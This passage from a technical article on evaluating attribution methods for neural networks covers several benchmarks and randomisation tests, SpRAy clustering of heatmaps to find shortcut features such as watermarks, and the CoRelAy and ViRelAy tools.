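The first map scores better when the test deletes the most important feature first, because removing x₁ destroys the whole product x₁x₂. The second scores better when the test deletes the least important feature first, because x₃ contributes the same amount without the other features. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024), Blücher and colleagues tested 40 ways of filling in deleted pixels and found that these choices led to contradictory rankings. They propose subtracting the first average from the second, which here gives 0 for the first map and 0.1 for the second. They report that rankings by this difference were consistent across the fill-in strategies.

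*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that uses trained networks to rank 17 explanation methods on images by several deletion tests. Pixel flipping removes individual pixels, whereas region perturbation removes patches and IROF removes irregular segments of the image.

| Method | Pixel flipping | Region perturbation | IROF | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
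| Occlusion | 16 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Expected gradients | 4 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| LRP for attention | 1 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| LIME | 17 | 16 | 12 | 10 |

Occlusion ranks third in one test and next to last in another. It computes its scores by hiding patches of the image, which may be why it does better when the test also removes patches or segments. A version of LRP for attention layers comes first in three tests and 16th in the fourth. It works only on transformers, so its ranks come from one of the three network types. Each rank combines results from several datasets, so a single unusual image is unlikely to explain these reversals. But the tests differ in several ways at once, so the table does not isolate the effect of the fill-in value or the size of the deleted area.

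### The model randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues designed their randomisation test to catch methods whose heatmaps barely depend on the network. Some later researchers used it to rank methods, treating a larger change in the heatmap as better. Binder and colleagues argued against ranking methods this way in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023). A method that returns random noise reveals nothing about the model, but it would get an almost perfect score because it produces a completely different map every time.

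Their other objection is to randomising from the output down. When only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still compute what they learned in training, and their strongest signals still tend to contribute the most. Suppose two channels in a lower layer have activations of 10 and 1, and the layer above multiplies each by a random weight from the same zero-mean normal distribution. The first channel makes the larger contribution in about 94% of cases. A faithful heatmap should then still highlight the part of the image that activates the first channel. That heatmap would rank lower for resembling the original, although it correctly describes the partly random network.

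This objection applies more to rankings than to the original use of the test, since a heatmap that stays the same after full randomisation is still suspect. But among methods whose heatmaps do change, a larger change is not evidence of greater faithfulness.

The test's settings also matter. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) cites work by Binder, Hedström and others on the effects of normalisation, randomisation order and similarity measures. A simple example of a setting is whether the signs of the scores are kept, and ignoring them changed the result for IG in the 2018 study. A toolkit that takes absolute values by default could therefore fail a method that another toolkit passes.

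Hedström and colleagues proposed two revisions in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One averages the heatmaps over several noisy copies of the input before comparing them, so that random speckle has less effect on their similarity. The other randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes, so the result doesn't depend on the order in which layers are randomised or on the choice of a similarity measure. One way to measure complexity is entropy, which is 0 for a four-pixel map with its whole score on one pixel and ln 4, about 1.39, for a map with equal scores on all four. A large rise in entropy means that the trained network gave a more concentrated map than the random one, though the map could still be concentrated on the wrong pixels.

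### What Quantus standardises

Quantus provides one interface for many metrics, of which Peter and colleagues counted 36. The user supplies a model, inputs, labels and attributions, and gets a score for each input. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* groups the metrics by purpose. Besides faithfulness and randomisation, the groups cover robustness (whether small changes to the input alter the explanation), localisation (whether the attributions fall inside a marked region), complexity, and formal properties such as completeness. Two laboratories that use the same version of Quantus run the same code for each metric, so neither has to implement it from a paper's description.

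Researchers who use the same metric still have to agree on its settings. The tutorial scores explanations with faithfulness correlation, which repeatedly replaces a random subset of pixels and correlates the fall in the output with the sum of those pixels' attributions. The user can set the number of repetitions (100 in the tutorial), the size of the subset (224 pixels), the fill-in value (black), the function that replaces the pixels and the measure of correlation. In a 224 by 224 image, 224 pixels are less than half a percent of the total. Replacing so few may barely change the output, while replacing half the pixels might leave an image the network cannot classify.

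When a user creates this metric, the software warns that the score is probably sensitive to the fill-in value, the subset size and the number of repetitions, as Quantus' *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis* shows. The number of repetitions is the easiest to deal with. With 100 independent subsets and a true correlation near zero, the standard error is about 0.1, so scores of 0.05 and 0.10 for one image may differ only by chance. More repetitions would reduce that error, but they would not help with the choice between a black and a blurred fill-in, because the two settings measure different things.

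*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on transformers and convolutional networks, fixes every setting in a single Quantus configuration. It says that earlier studies used inconsistent fill-in values, datasets and masking thresholds, and that a fixed configuration ensures that the remaining differences come from the networks. Fixing the settings makes the comparison easier to repeat, but the black patches could disrupt one type of network more than the other. The result would then depend partly on the choice of black as the fill-in value. Repeating the comparison with another value would show whether this happens.

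In 2023, Hedström and colleagues introduced MetaQuantus, a companion package that tests the metrics themselves, in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. Nobody knows the correct attributions for a trained network, so MetaQuantus tests how a metric responds to changes in the inputs or the network's weights. A minor change should leave the scores and the ranking of methods about the same, while a disruptive change should alter the scores. The package combines the results into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is best. According to Quantus' *Tutorial INVICTA Spring School 2024*, MetaQuantus supports PyTorch, TensorFlow and several types of data, as Quantus does.

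Passing both tests rules out some unsuitable metrics, but a metric can pass without measuring faithfulness. A metric that returned random numbers would fail the test with the minor change, and one that always returned the same number would fail the test with the disruptive change. A score for how concentrated the heatmap is, however, might pass both, because it could remain stable under slight noise and change a lot when the weights are random.

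A correct metric might also fail the test. A linear model's gradient has an infidelity of zero whatever the weights are. If the test replaced the weights with random ones and recomputed the gradient, infidelity would still be zero, and the software would count this as a failure to respond. MetaQuantus can therefore help researchers choose between metrics with similar aims, but its score does not directly measure whether a metric is valid.

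### Benchmarks with fixed data and models

Unlike a toolkit, a benchmark also fixes the data and the trained models. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) combines eight tabular datasets with two trained models for each, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The first version included six attribution methods, a random baseline and metrics for faithfulness, stability and fairness. A researcher with a new method can run it on the same models and compare the scores on a public leaderboard.

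One dataset is synthetic, so that the correct explanations are known. But if the labels depend only on features A and B, and features C and D are closely correlated with them, a model may learn to use C and D instead. A benchmark that uses A and B as the correct answer would then mark a faithful explanation as wrong. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by making the features independent within well-separated clusters of data. They prove that any accurate model must then follow the intended explanation. The other seven datasets in OpenXAI are real, although Seth and Sankarapu criticise it for relying on synthetic data.

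For the real datasets, Agarwal and colleagues use logistic regression to get reference explanations. The table shows results for HELOC, a credit dataset. The first column of scores is the rank correlation between each method's explanations and the reference. The second is the average change in the predicted probability after perturbing the features that the method ranks highest. Higher is better in both columns.

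| Method | Rank correlation with reference | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.076 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.045 |
| Gradient times input | 0.291 | 0.046 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.039 |

Plain gradients correlate perfectly with the reference because the reference is the model's weights, and the gradient of a logistic regression is those weights multiplied by one common factor. SHAP instead multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average in the background data. This measures the feature's contribution to the prediction, so SHAP's lower score is not evidence of an error. If the benchmark used contributions as the reference, SHAP would score near the top and plain gradients much lower.

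Agarwal and colleagues report a perfect score for IG, but they almost certainly left out the multiplication by the input, as some attribution libraries allow. With a zero baseline, the usual formula would rank the features of a logistic regression exactly as gradient times input does, and that method's correlation is only 0.291. Their result therefore does not apply to IG as most papers define it.

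The second column does not necessarily confirm the first. If the test makes random changes of similar size to every feature, the features with the largest weights will have the most effect, and plain gradients will again have the advantage.

The ranking is different for stability, which Agarwal and colleagues measure as the relative change in an explanation after a small change to the input. On one such metric, where lower is better, LIME has a logarithmic score of 12.17 on the synthetic data, close to the 12.34 for random explanations, while IG has −0.70. LIME is therefore near the bottom for stability, even though it is near the top for faithfulness. Part of the instability may be sampling noise, which a larger sample would reduce.

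LATEC covers many more combinations of method, network, dataset and metric than OpenXAI. Klein and colleagues used images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three network architectures for each. On images, 14 methods run on each of the two convolutional networks and 17 on the transformer, and these 45 pairs of method and network give 2,700 combinations across three datasets and 20 metrics. The scans add 2,700 more. The point clouds add only 2,160 because fewer methods work on them, which brings the total to 7,560. Klein and colleagues also published the 326,790 heatmaps and 378,000 scores, so other researchers can test a new metric without recomputing the attributions.

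Expected gradients did best overall on faithfulness and robustness, although no method did well on every criterion and type of data. Some of the methods with the smoothest heatmaps, such as GradCAM++, scored worst on the three complexity metrics. Klein and colleagues think this is because these metrics treat each pixel separately, so one compact region counts as more complex than a few scattered pixels, and they advise caution with the complexity rankings. The study is also limited because they tuned the attribution methods' settings by inspecting heatmaps, although a check on the top five methods suggested that reasonable settings gave similar rankings.

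### Whether rankings agree

Klein and colleagues tested how consistently the metrics ranked each method. For every combination of image dataset and network, they checked whether a method's ranks varied significantly less than random ranks would. Ranks were this consistent in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, expected gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, ScoreCAM and DeepLIFT. At the significance level they used, random ranks would pass in about 10% of cases. With at most 11 metrics per criterion, the test can easily miss moderate agreement, so not all of the remaining 73% are cases of real conflict.

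Metrics also agree more easily when a method does badly. On faithfulness for images, Kernel SHAP's ranks range from 8 to 17, and most are 13 or worse. Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting both a method's average rank and the spread of its ranks. This makes disagreement visible, but the average still depends on which metrics the researchers include. If several metrics are deletion tests with the same flaw, the average counts that flaw several times.

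Rankings generally carried over between datasets and networks within the same type of data. GradCAM and its relatives were exceptions, as was LRP, which needed different rules on transformers. Rankings changed much more between types of data. For example, LIME's median rank for faithfulness was 16 out of 17 on images and 6 out of 14 on point clouds. When Klein and colleagues compared their image results with 18 earlier studies, some matched, such as the low faithfulness of LIME, but others did not, including earlier findings that LRP was highly faithful and IG was not.

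More recent studies have found that rankings can change with a single setting. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) examines scores that compare a heatmap with a marked region, such as a lesion in a medical image. The code first keeps only the pixels above a threshold, then divides the area shared with the lesion by the total area covered by either. Suppose the lesion occupies the first two of four pixels:

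| Heatmap | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The second heatmap scores better at the higher threshold, and the first scores better at the lower one. On real images, *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* reports that gradient methods did better with low thresholds, while LIME's scores hardly depended on the threshold. It reports reversals of more than 200 percentage points, which must be relative differences because the score cannot exceed 100%. To address this, it averages the score over all thresholds. This removes the arbitrary choice of threshold, but if the thresholds apply to the heatmap's values themselves, squaring every value could still change the average score without changing the order of the pixels.

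*Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) compares soft versions of alignment metrics, which use graded scores, with hard versions of the same metrics, which use yes-or-no masks. Each version ranks several reference masks by how well an attribution method matches them. The paper measures agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The highest agreement was 0.67, on two-dimensional synthetic data, which means that about 83% of pairs of masks kept their order. Even there, the best match changed for one of the four attribution methods. The top two masks were more stable than the single best one, so switching versions mostly reordered masks that were already plausible.

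Some settings matter less. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents as both text and images, varied the share of the input that two faithfulness metrics perturb and found very similar rankings at 20%, 40% and 60%. Occlusion was among the best methods for faithfulness, and DeepLIFT was near the bottom on most metrics. But in LATEC's deletion test on images, DeepLIFT came second and occlusion 15th. Both results may be right, because the models and data are so different, but neither ranking would be a safe guide for the other task.

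*DocXEval* also tested whether the differences between methods were statistically significant, and many were not. Two methods that are effectively tied can swap ranks between metrics by chance, so some of the reversals in other studies may also be noise. If a ranking has no error bars, readers cannot tell such ties from real disagreements between metrics.

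## Analysing explanations across a whole dataset

Evaluation scores are usually averages over many images, but a claim about how a model behaves may rest on a few hand-picked heatmaps. Readers cannot check how the researchers picked them or how many less convincing ones they left out.

Even a random sample of heatmaps can miss a recurring pattern. If a model relies on a watermark for 5% of its predictions, ten randomly drawn heatmaps have a 60% chance of showing no sign of it. It takes 59 heatmaps to have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Looking at every heatmap would avoid this problem, but ImageNet has more than a million training images, and a tired person may overlook an obvious pattern.

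Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to automate part of this work. It computes a heatmap for every image of a class and groups similar ones, so a person only has to look at some examples from each group.

### How SpRAy groups heatmaps

The analysis runs on one class at a time:

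1. Compute an attribution for every image, normally with LRP.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size and, if necessary, normalise them.
3. Link each heatmap to its k nearest neighbours, which are the k heatmaps whose scores differ from its own the least.
4. Turn the links into a matrix called the graph Laplacian, and compute its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
5. Look for a gap between successive eigenvalues, which suggests how many groups there are.
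6. Use the eigenvectors as new coordinates for the heatmaps, and run an ordinary clustering algorithm on them.
7. Draw the heatmaps as points on a two-dimensional map, and inspect the images in each cluster.

In the second step, Lapuschkin and colleagues summed the relevance in each cell of a 20 by 20 grid, which reduces a heatmap of 227 by 227 pixels from 51,529 numbers to 400. When LRP starts from the logit, normalisation matters because a larger logit for one image can put two heatmaps with the same pattern far apart.

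The graph Laplacian is

L = D − W

- W is the affinity matrix. Its entry wᵢⱼ is 1 if heatmap i is among the k nearest neighbours of heatmap j or the other way round, and 0 otherwise.
- D is a diagonal matrix that contains the number of links each heatmap has.

An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per heatmap, that L multiplies by a single factor, called the eigenvalue. For any list v, the product vᵀLv equals the sum of (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all linked pairs. If a group of heatmaps has no links to the others, and v is 1 for its members and 0 for the rest, this sum is zero because no link joins a 1 to a 0. Each separate group therefore contributes one eigenvalue of zero.

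A small example has four heatmaps of horse photographs, each reduced to two numbers:

| Heatmap | Relevance in the corner | Relevance on the animal | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.1 | Q |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.2 | P |
| R | 0.2 | 0.8 | S |
| S | 0.1 | 0.9 | R |

With k = 1, the only links are P–Q and R–S. Every heatmap has one link, so D has ones on the diagonal, and the Laplacian is

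| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| S | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) gives all zeros, so both are eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of 0. Multiplying it by (1, −1, 0, 0) gives (2, −2, 0, 0), so this eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 2, as does (0, 0, 1, −1). The eigenvalues are therefore 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each group.

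Each heatmap's coordinates are its entries in the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. P and Q are both at (1, 0), while R and S are both at (0, 1), so any clustering algorithm will separate the two pairs from each other.

Real groups usually have some links between them. If Q and R had an affinity of 0.1 instead of 0, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is exactly zero, but the large gap after the second still indicates two groups. When groups overlap heavily, there is no clear gap, and the analyst has to judge how many clusters to use.

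Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised Laplacian, D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2), to compare the eigenvalues of classes with different numbers of images. They set k, the number of neighbours, to log(n) for n heatmaps, but did not give the base. For 1,000 heatmaps, k is about 7 with the natural logarithm and 3 with base 10. They reported similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50, and with links weighted by distance.

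*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that SpRAy's developers did not explicitly say why they chose spectral clustering over other methods. One possible reason is that it follows chains of neighbours, so it can find long or curved groups that k-means would split. The study also tried SpRAy on handwritten digits after colouring half of the zeros red. The heatmaps for the zeros formed two clusters, one for images that the model recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape.

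### Horses and aeroplanes in PASCAL VOC

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers on the test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of the image and passes the summary to a linear model. The two were almost equally good at ranking images with horses above images without them, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

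The heatmaps for horses were very different. Those of the Fisher vector classifier had clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues, and Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies:

- recognising the horse and its rider;
- recognising a source tag, a line of text naming the photographs' origin, in portrait images;
- recognising hurdles and other parts of a riding competition;
- recognising the source tag in landscape images.

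About a fifth of the horse images had the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed it from one of these images, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture as a horse.

The tag fills two of the four clusters, probably because its position in the grid changes with the shape of the photograph. SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so the number of clusters may differ from the number of strategies. The algorithm also doesn't name the clusters, so a person had to notice the tag in the images it grouped together.

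For the network's heatmaps, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single group. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the same when they clustered the photographs instead of the heatmaps. The separate clusters therefore reflect how the Fisher vector classifier used the images, and clustering only the photographs would probably not have revealed them.

The horse result tests SpRAy on a known problem, since members of the team had already found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps. The aeroplane result is better evidence that SpRAy can find something new. The neural network needed square inputs, so the code padded each photograph by repeating its edge pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips. SpRAy isolated a small cluster of heatmaps with high relevance along the top and bottom edges. Lapuschkin and colleagues had previously inspected heatmaps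 for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

They then filled the space in other ways, and random noise lowered the network's aeroplane scores the most. On images without aeroplanes, strips in a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself, with the strips as an additional cue.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also used the eigenvalues to help decide which classes to inspect. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, and a small second eigenvalue suggests at least two weakly connected groups. When they ranked the classes by the second eigenvalue for the Fisher vector classifier, horses came first and boats second, with a noticeable jump before the third class. The boat heatmaps showed that the classifier relied on the water and counted parts of the boats as evidence against a boat.

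SpRAy can also show how much of the time a model uses a strategy. Lapuschkin and colleagues recorded about 95 seconds of a network playing the video game Pinball and clustered the heatmaps for its moves. For roughly 30% of the recording, the network directed the ball toward a target at the top right. For about 50%, it moved the ball up and down through a target at the top left. A few selected frames could have shown both strategies but not these proportions.

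### From 20 classes to 1,000

A person can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes, but doing so for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet is impractical. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) added a score, τ, that ranks classes by how well their clusters separate. The score uses Fisher discriminant analysis, which finds directions in which the clusters are far apart relative to the spread within each cluster.

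In one dimension, the idea of separability is to divide the sum of the squared distances of the cluster means from the overall mean by the sum of the squared distances of the points from their own cluster means. Suppose one cluster has points at 0 and 2 and another has points at 8 and 10. The cluster means are 1 and 9, and the overall mean is 5. The first sum is 16 + 16 = 32 and the second is 4, so the ratio is 8. If the second cluster is at 3 and 5 instead, the ratio is 4.5/4, or about 1.1. To get τ, the software averages the separability over several clusterings of the same class, so the score does not depend on one choice of the number of clusters.

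They also changed the two-dimensional map. The original version derived the map from the affinity matrix and the cluster labels from the eigenvectors. The newer version uses the eigenvectors for both, so the colours on the map match the visible groups more closely.

Anders, Weber and colleagues applied this to a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet and inspected the clusters that stood out. Several contained images with a suspicious common feature:

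| Class | What the images in the cluster share |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | The same watermark |
| Stole | Mannequins, with high relevance on the head |
| Carton | A watermark in Chinese characters in the centre and another in Latin letters in the corner |
| Laptop | Almost the same computer-drawn laptop, with different patterns on the lid |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Swimming trunks | Men's upper bodies |

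The cluster of male upper bodies was harder to find than the others. For laptops and mountain bikes, the clusters separated best when SpRAy used attributions for the pixels, but for swimming trunks it worked best with attributions for the fourth of the network layers the team examined. Even then, the upper bodies ranked third out of 32 clusters by contribution to the score, behind two clusters of ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, so someone who stopped after the top cluster would have missed them.

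To test the ranking, the team looked through the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random, and judged whether each had a suspicious feature. Among the top 20, classes with such a feature tended to have higher scores than those without. The team concluded that a large τ is an excellent indicator of Clever Hans behaviour. But among the 63 random classes, which are the fairest test of the ranking as a whole, τ separated classes with and without such a feature about as well as chance. This estimate is rough because few of the random classes had a suspicious feature. The labels also depend on the team's judgement, and another group might have labelled the classes differently. As the team acknowledges, a class with a low τ can still have such a feature.

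Planted features show more clearly what SpRAy misses. The same team made ten versions of a dataset of handwritten digits, each with 20% of one digit in a distinctive colour, and trained a network on each version. The coloured and white images separated well for six of the ten digits. For two others, the network had barely learned the colour, so there was little to find. For the digit 8, SpRAy missed a shortcut that the network was using, as τ was close to zero even though the network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8.

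The team kept the attributions for the three colour channels separate in this test. Many researchers sum them to draw a heatmap, but that would have discarded some of the information that distinguished the colours. A choice that seems to affect only the display can therefore determine whether SpRAy could find the problem.

### Building an analysis in CoRelAy

Lapuschkin and colleagues used the general-purpose library scikit-learn for the clustering and the map. CoRelAy, one of the three packages in the 2026 software paper by Anders and colleagues, is made for this kind of analysis. Its basic unit is the processor, a piece of code that performs one action, such as computing distances or running k-means. Each processor declares its settings with their types and default values.

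A pipeline is a template of tasks, such as embedding and clustering. Each task has a default processor, and the user can substitute another without rewriting the rest. Two special processors control the flow of data. Parallel passes the same data to several processors, for example to k-means with different numbers of clusters. Sequential puts several actions into a single task. CoRelAy includes a ready-made SpRAy pipeline, so a user can start from that and change only the steps they need to.

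If the user gives a processor a storage file, CoRelAy saves the processor's result there. It labels the result with a hash, a short code computed from the input data and the settings. When the pipeline runs again, CoRelAy computes the hash first and loads the saved result if the hash matches. Suppose a researcher changes a setting of t-SNE, a method for drawing two-dimensional maps. The distances and eigenvectors have the same inputs and settings as before, so CoRelAy loads them and recomputes only the map. If the researcher changes the number of neighbours, the affinity matrix changes, so CoRelAy also recomputes every later step that depends on it.

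The cache saves time and reduces the risk of combining a new map with old clusters. But a second run that loads its results from the cache isn't an independent check. A method with a random starting point, such as t-SNE, can give a different map each time, which the cache hides by returning the first one. To test how stable a result is, researchers should run the pipeline with an empty storage file and several seeds. They should also do this after a software update, because a hash of the data and settings may not change when the code behind a processor does.

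A short example in the preprint of the software paper shows why a working script is better than a description. According to the caption, Anders and colleagues run k-means with 2 to 20 clusters, but the code uses Python's `range(2, 20)`, which stops at 19. The code also imports the NumPy library as `np` but then calls it `numpy`, so it stops with an error before the analysis begins. Both mistakes are easy to fix, but a reader who had only the caption would run a slightly different analysis.

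To check that the SpRAy pipeline gives reasonable results, Anders and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They set up ten two-class tasks and, in each, put a grey box of 2 by 2 pixels in half of the images of one class. They trained five networks per task on these images and five on clean ones. Putting the box on test images of the other class reduced the accuracy of the networks trained with it, so these networks had clearly learned to use the box. Their separability score was considerably higher on some tasks but not all, much like the earlier result on handwritten digits.

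### Viewing and sharing it in ViRelAy

ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser. A project consists of the images, a list of class names, the attributions, the results from CoRelAy and a text file that links them. The large files use HDF5, a standard format for scientific data. Each project has one dataset and one attribution method but can contain any number of analyses. A user can open several projects and switch between them.

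The centre of the screen shows the two-dimensional map, with each image as a point coloured by cluster. The eigenvalues and a list of clusters with their image counts appear beside it. When the user selects points, ViRelAy shows the images, their heatmaps, or the heatmaps laid over grey copies of the images.

Anders and colleagues demonstrate this by repeating the analysis of the Fisher vector classifier. The map for birds is one even cloud, while the map for horses has several small clusters away from the main group. The photographs in one of these clusters have a copyright notice at the bottom, and the heatmaps are brightest on the notice. The new software therefore recovers the old finding, but this isn't an independent replication, because three members of the 2019 team also worked on the software paper. The 2019 paper distinguishes the clusters with the notice by the orientation of the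 photographs, whereas the software paper reports a slightly different notice in each outlying cluster.

The user can export a view as a small file or share it as a link. Both save the chosen analysis, clustering, map, colours and selected points. A colleague with the same project can open the view and see exactly which images the user meant by "the watermark cluster". The view is of little use without the project files.

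| Part of the study | What the shared files preserve | What a second laboratory still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | The scores, true labels and predictions | The trained model, the code that prepares the images and the attribution script |
| Clusters and map | The results, and the settings if the researchers stored them | The CoRelAy script and software versions |
| Selected examples | The exact points, through an exported view | The project files |
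| Interpretation | The images and heatmaps behind it | Its own judgement |

Researchers who have the attributions can rerun the clustering with different settings even if they cannot run the model. They can also count how many images in a cluster contain a watermark and look for images with the same watermark outside the cluster. This lets them check the choice of examples, which they could not do with only a few printed heatmaps.

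Recomputing the attributions from a ViRelAy project alone is harder. The project file has fields for the method's name and for whether the attributions explain the true or the predicted class. But a name such as "LRP" does not specify the rules or canonization, so the laboratory also needs the script that ran Zennit.

### Concepts, tables and brain scans

Anders and colleagues write that researchers can also use CoRelAy to build Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), an analysis that Dreyer and colleagues presented in 2024. PCX groups predictions by the internal features the network used rather than by the position of relevant pixels. These features are typically channels in a layer, and each may respond to something recognisable, such as stripes or lettering.

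For every image of a class, PCX records how much relevance each channel receives. It then fits a few bell-shaped distributions to these lists of numbers. The centre of each distribution is a prototype, a typical way the network recognises the class. If a new prediction is far from all the prototypes, the network may be using an unusual strategy. Because PCX does not depend on where a feature appears, it might group the portrait and landscape horse images with tags together. However, somebody has to work out what the channels respond to, and some respond to several unrelated things.

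Tables are easier in one respect, since each column has the same meaning in every row. Researchers often summarise a model by averaging the absolute SHAP values in each column. This average is simple to report and covers every row, but it can hide the different strategies a model uses for different rows. Suppose age has a SHAP value of 0.4 for half the patients and 0 for the others, while blood pressure has 0 for the first half and 0.4 for the others. Both averages are 0.2, although no patient has that value for either feature. Clustering the patients by their SHAP values would separate the two halves. SHAP values are all in the units of the model's output, so researchers don't have to decide how many years of age are equivalent to one unit of blood pressure, as they would when clustering the original data.

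The choice of what to cluster also affects what a study can show. Bensmail's study of tumour genes grouped models rather than patients, so it could not show whether one model relies on different genes for different patients.

Researchers have also applied dataset-wide analysis to medical images. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) uses SpRAy to study classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Skull-stripping is a routine step that removes everything except the brain from a scan. The outline it leaves could give a classifier a cue that has little to do with brain tissue.

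The study computes LRP heatmaps, reduces both the scans and the heatmaps to a resolution of 2 mm, which leaves one eighth as many points as 1 mm, and clusters them. It uses the eigenvalue gap to choose well-separated groups and calculates an average heatmap for each. Averaging would make little sense for the horse photographs, where the animal is in a different place each time. It works better for brain scans if they are aligned, because each point then refers to roughly the same part of the brain in every patient. The average can show whether a whole group of predictions depends on the edge of the brain, whereas one patient's heatmap might be bright there by chance.

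## Checking whether a pattern found across a dataset is real

A cluster of heatmaps may exist because the model treats those images differently, or because of the analysis settings or the images themselves. Researchers can test each explanation, and these tests have given mixed results for SpRAy.

### Choices that create or hide clusters

The analyst makes a choice at every step of the SpRAy pipeline that Anders and colleagues describe in their 2026 software paper:

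| Choice | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Attribution rule | The z⁺ rule ignores negative contributions, so it can merge groups that differ only in the evidence against the class |
| Image resizing | A coarse grid mixes the relevance of a small mark with that of its surroundings |
| Number of neighbours | Too few can split one group, and too many can tie a small group to the rest |
| Number of clusters | k-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, even from one even cloud |
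| Seed for t-SNE or UMAP | Groups can move around the map, and the gaps between them can change |
| Reading of the map | The analyst decides which groups to open and which shared features look suspicious |

The number of neighbours has the most predictable effect. Suppose six images share a rare watermark. If SpRAy links every heatmap to its ten nearest neighbours, each of the six has at least five links to images without the watermark, so they cannot form a separate group. If it links each heatmap only to its nearest neighbour, even data without structure will split into many separate groups. A thousand random points on a plane form about 310 groups, and each adds an eigenvalue of zero.

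The seed for the map does not affect the cluster labels if the software computes them from the eigenvectors, but it can still affect what people find. In the 2019 study of ImageNet, Anders and colleagues noted that promising clusters often lay far from the other points on a UMAP map, and such maps can distort the distances between groups.

SpRAy's developers have varied some of these settings. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported similar results with coarser and finer grids. Anders and colleagues tried 2 to 32 clusters at several layers of a network and found that the separability score depended strongly on the layer. Neither study reports how stable the clusters are, meaning how often the same images stay together when the settings change.

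A researcher could check a cluster's stability by rerunning the analysis with other settings, or on random subsets of the images, and comparing the cluster's members across runs. If a cluster has 40 images in the first run and 50 in the second, with 35 in common, the Jaccard index is 35/55, or 0.64. A high index would show that the cluster does not depend on one setting, but not that the model uses whatever the images have in common.

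### Planting a known artefact

One way to test the whole analysis is to add an artefact, a feature that has nothing to do with the task, and see whether the analysis finds it:

1. Put the artefact in some of the training images of one class.
2. Train a network on them.
3. Add the artefact to test images of other classes to confirm that the network has learned to use it.
4. Run the analysis without telling the analyst what to look for.
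5. Check whether the images with the artefact form a cluster.

Anders and colleagues followed most of these steps in their test on coloured digits, although they knew which images had the colour. SpRAy missed the shortcut for the digit 8, and the separability score was high for the digit 1 even though colour affected that network's predictions comparatively little. A clear cluster therefore doesn't show how much a feature affects the predictions. Because the test used one network for each digit, it gives only a rough idea of how often SpRAy finds a planted shortcut.

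The result also depends on how the researchers plant the artefact. In another experiment, Anders and colleagues added a small patch to CIFAR-10 photographs in two ways. In the first version, they added it to 25% of the aeroplane images. In the second, they added it to 10% of all the images and relabelled those as aeroplanes. They then looked for the altered images with an older method that searches for outliers in the network's activations. It found them perfectly in the second version, with a ROC-AUC of 1.0, but did barely better than chance in the first.

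The relabelled images were easier to find because only the patch indicated their label. A naturally occurring watermark usually appears beside the right object, as in the first version. A laboratory that tests a detection method only on relabelled images could therefore greatly overestimate how well it will work on ordinary data.

### Adding or removing the suspected feature

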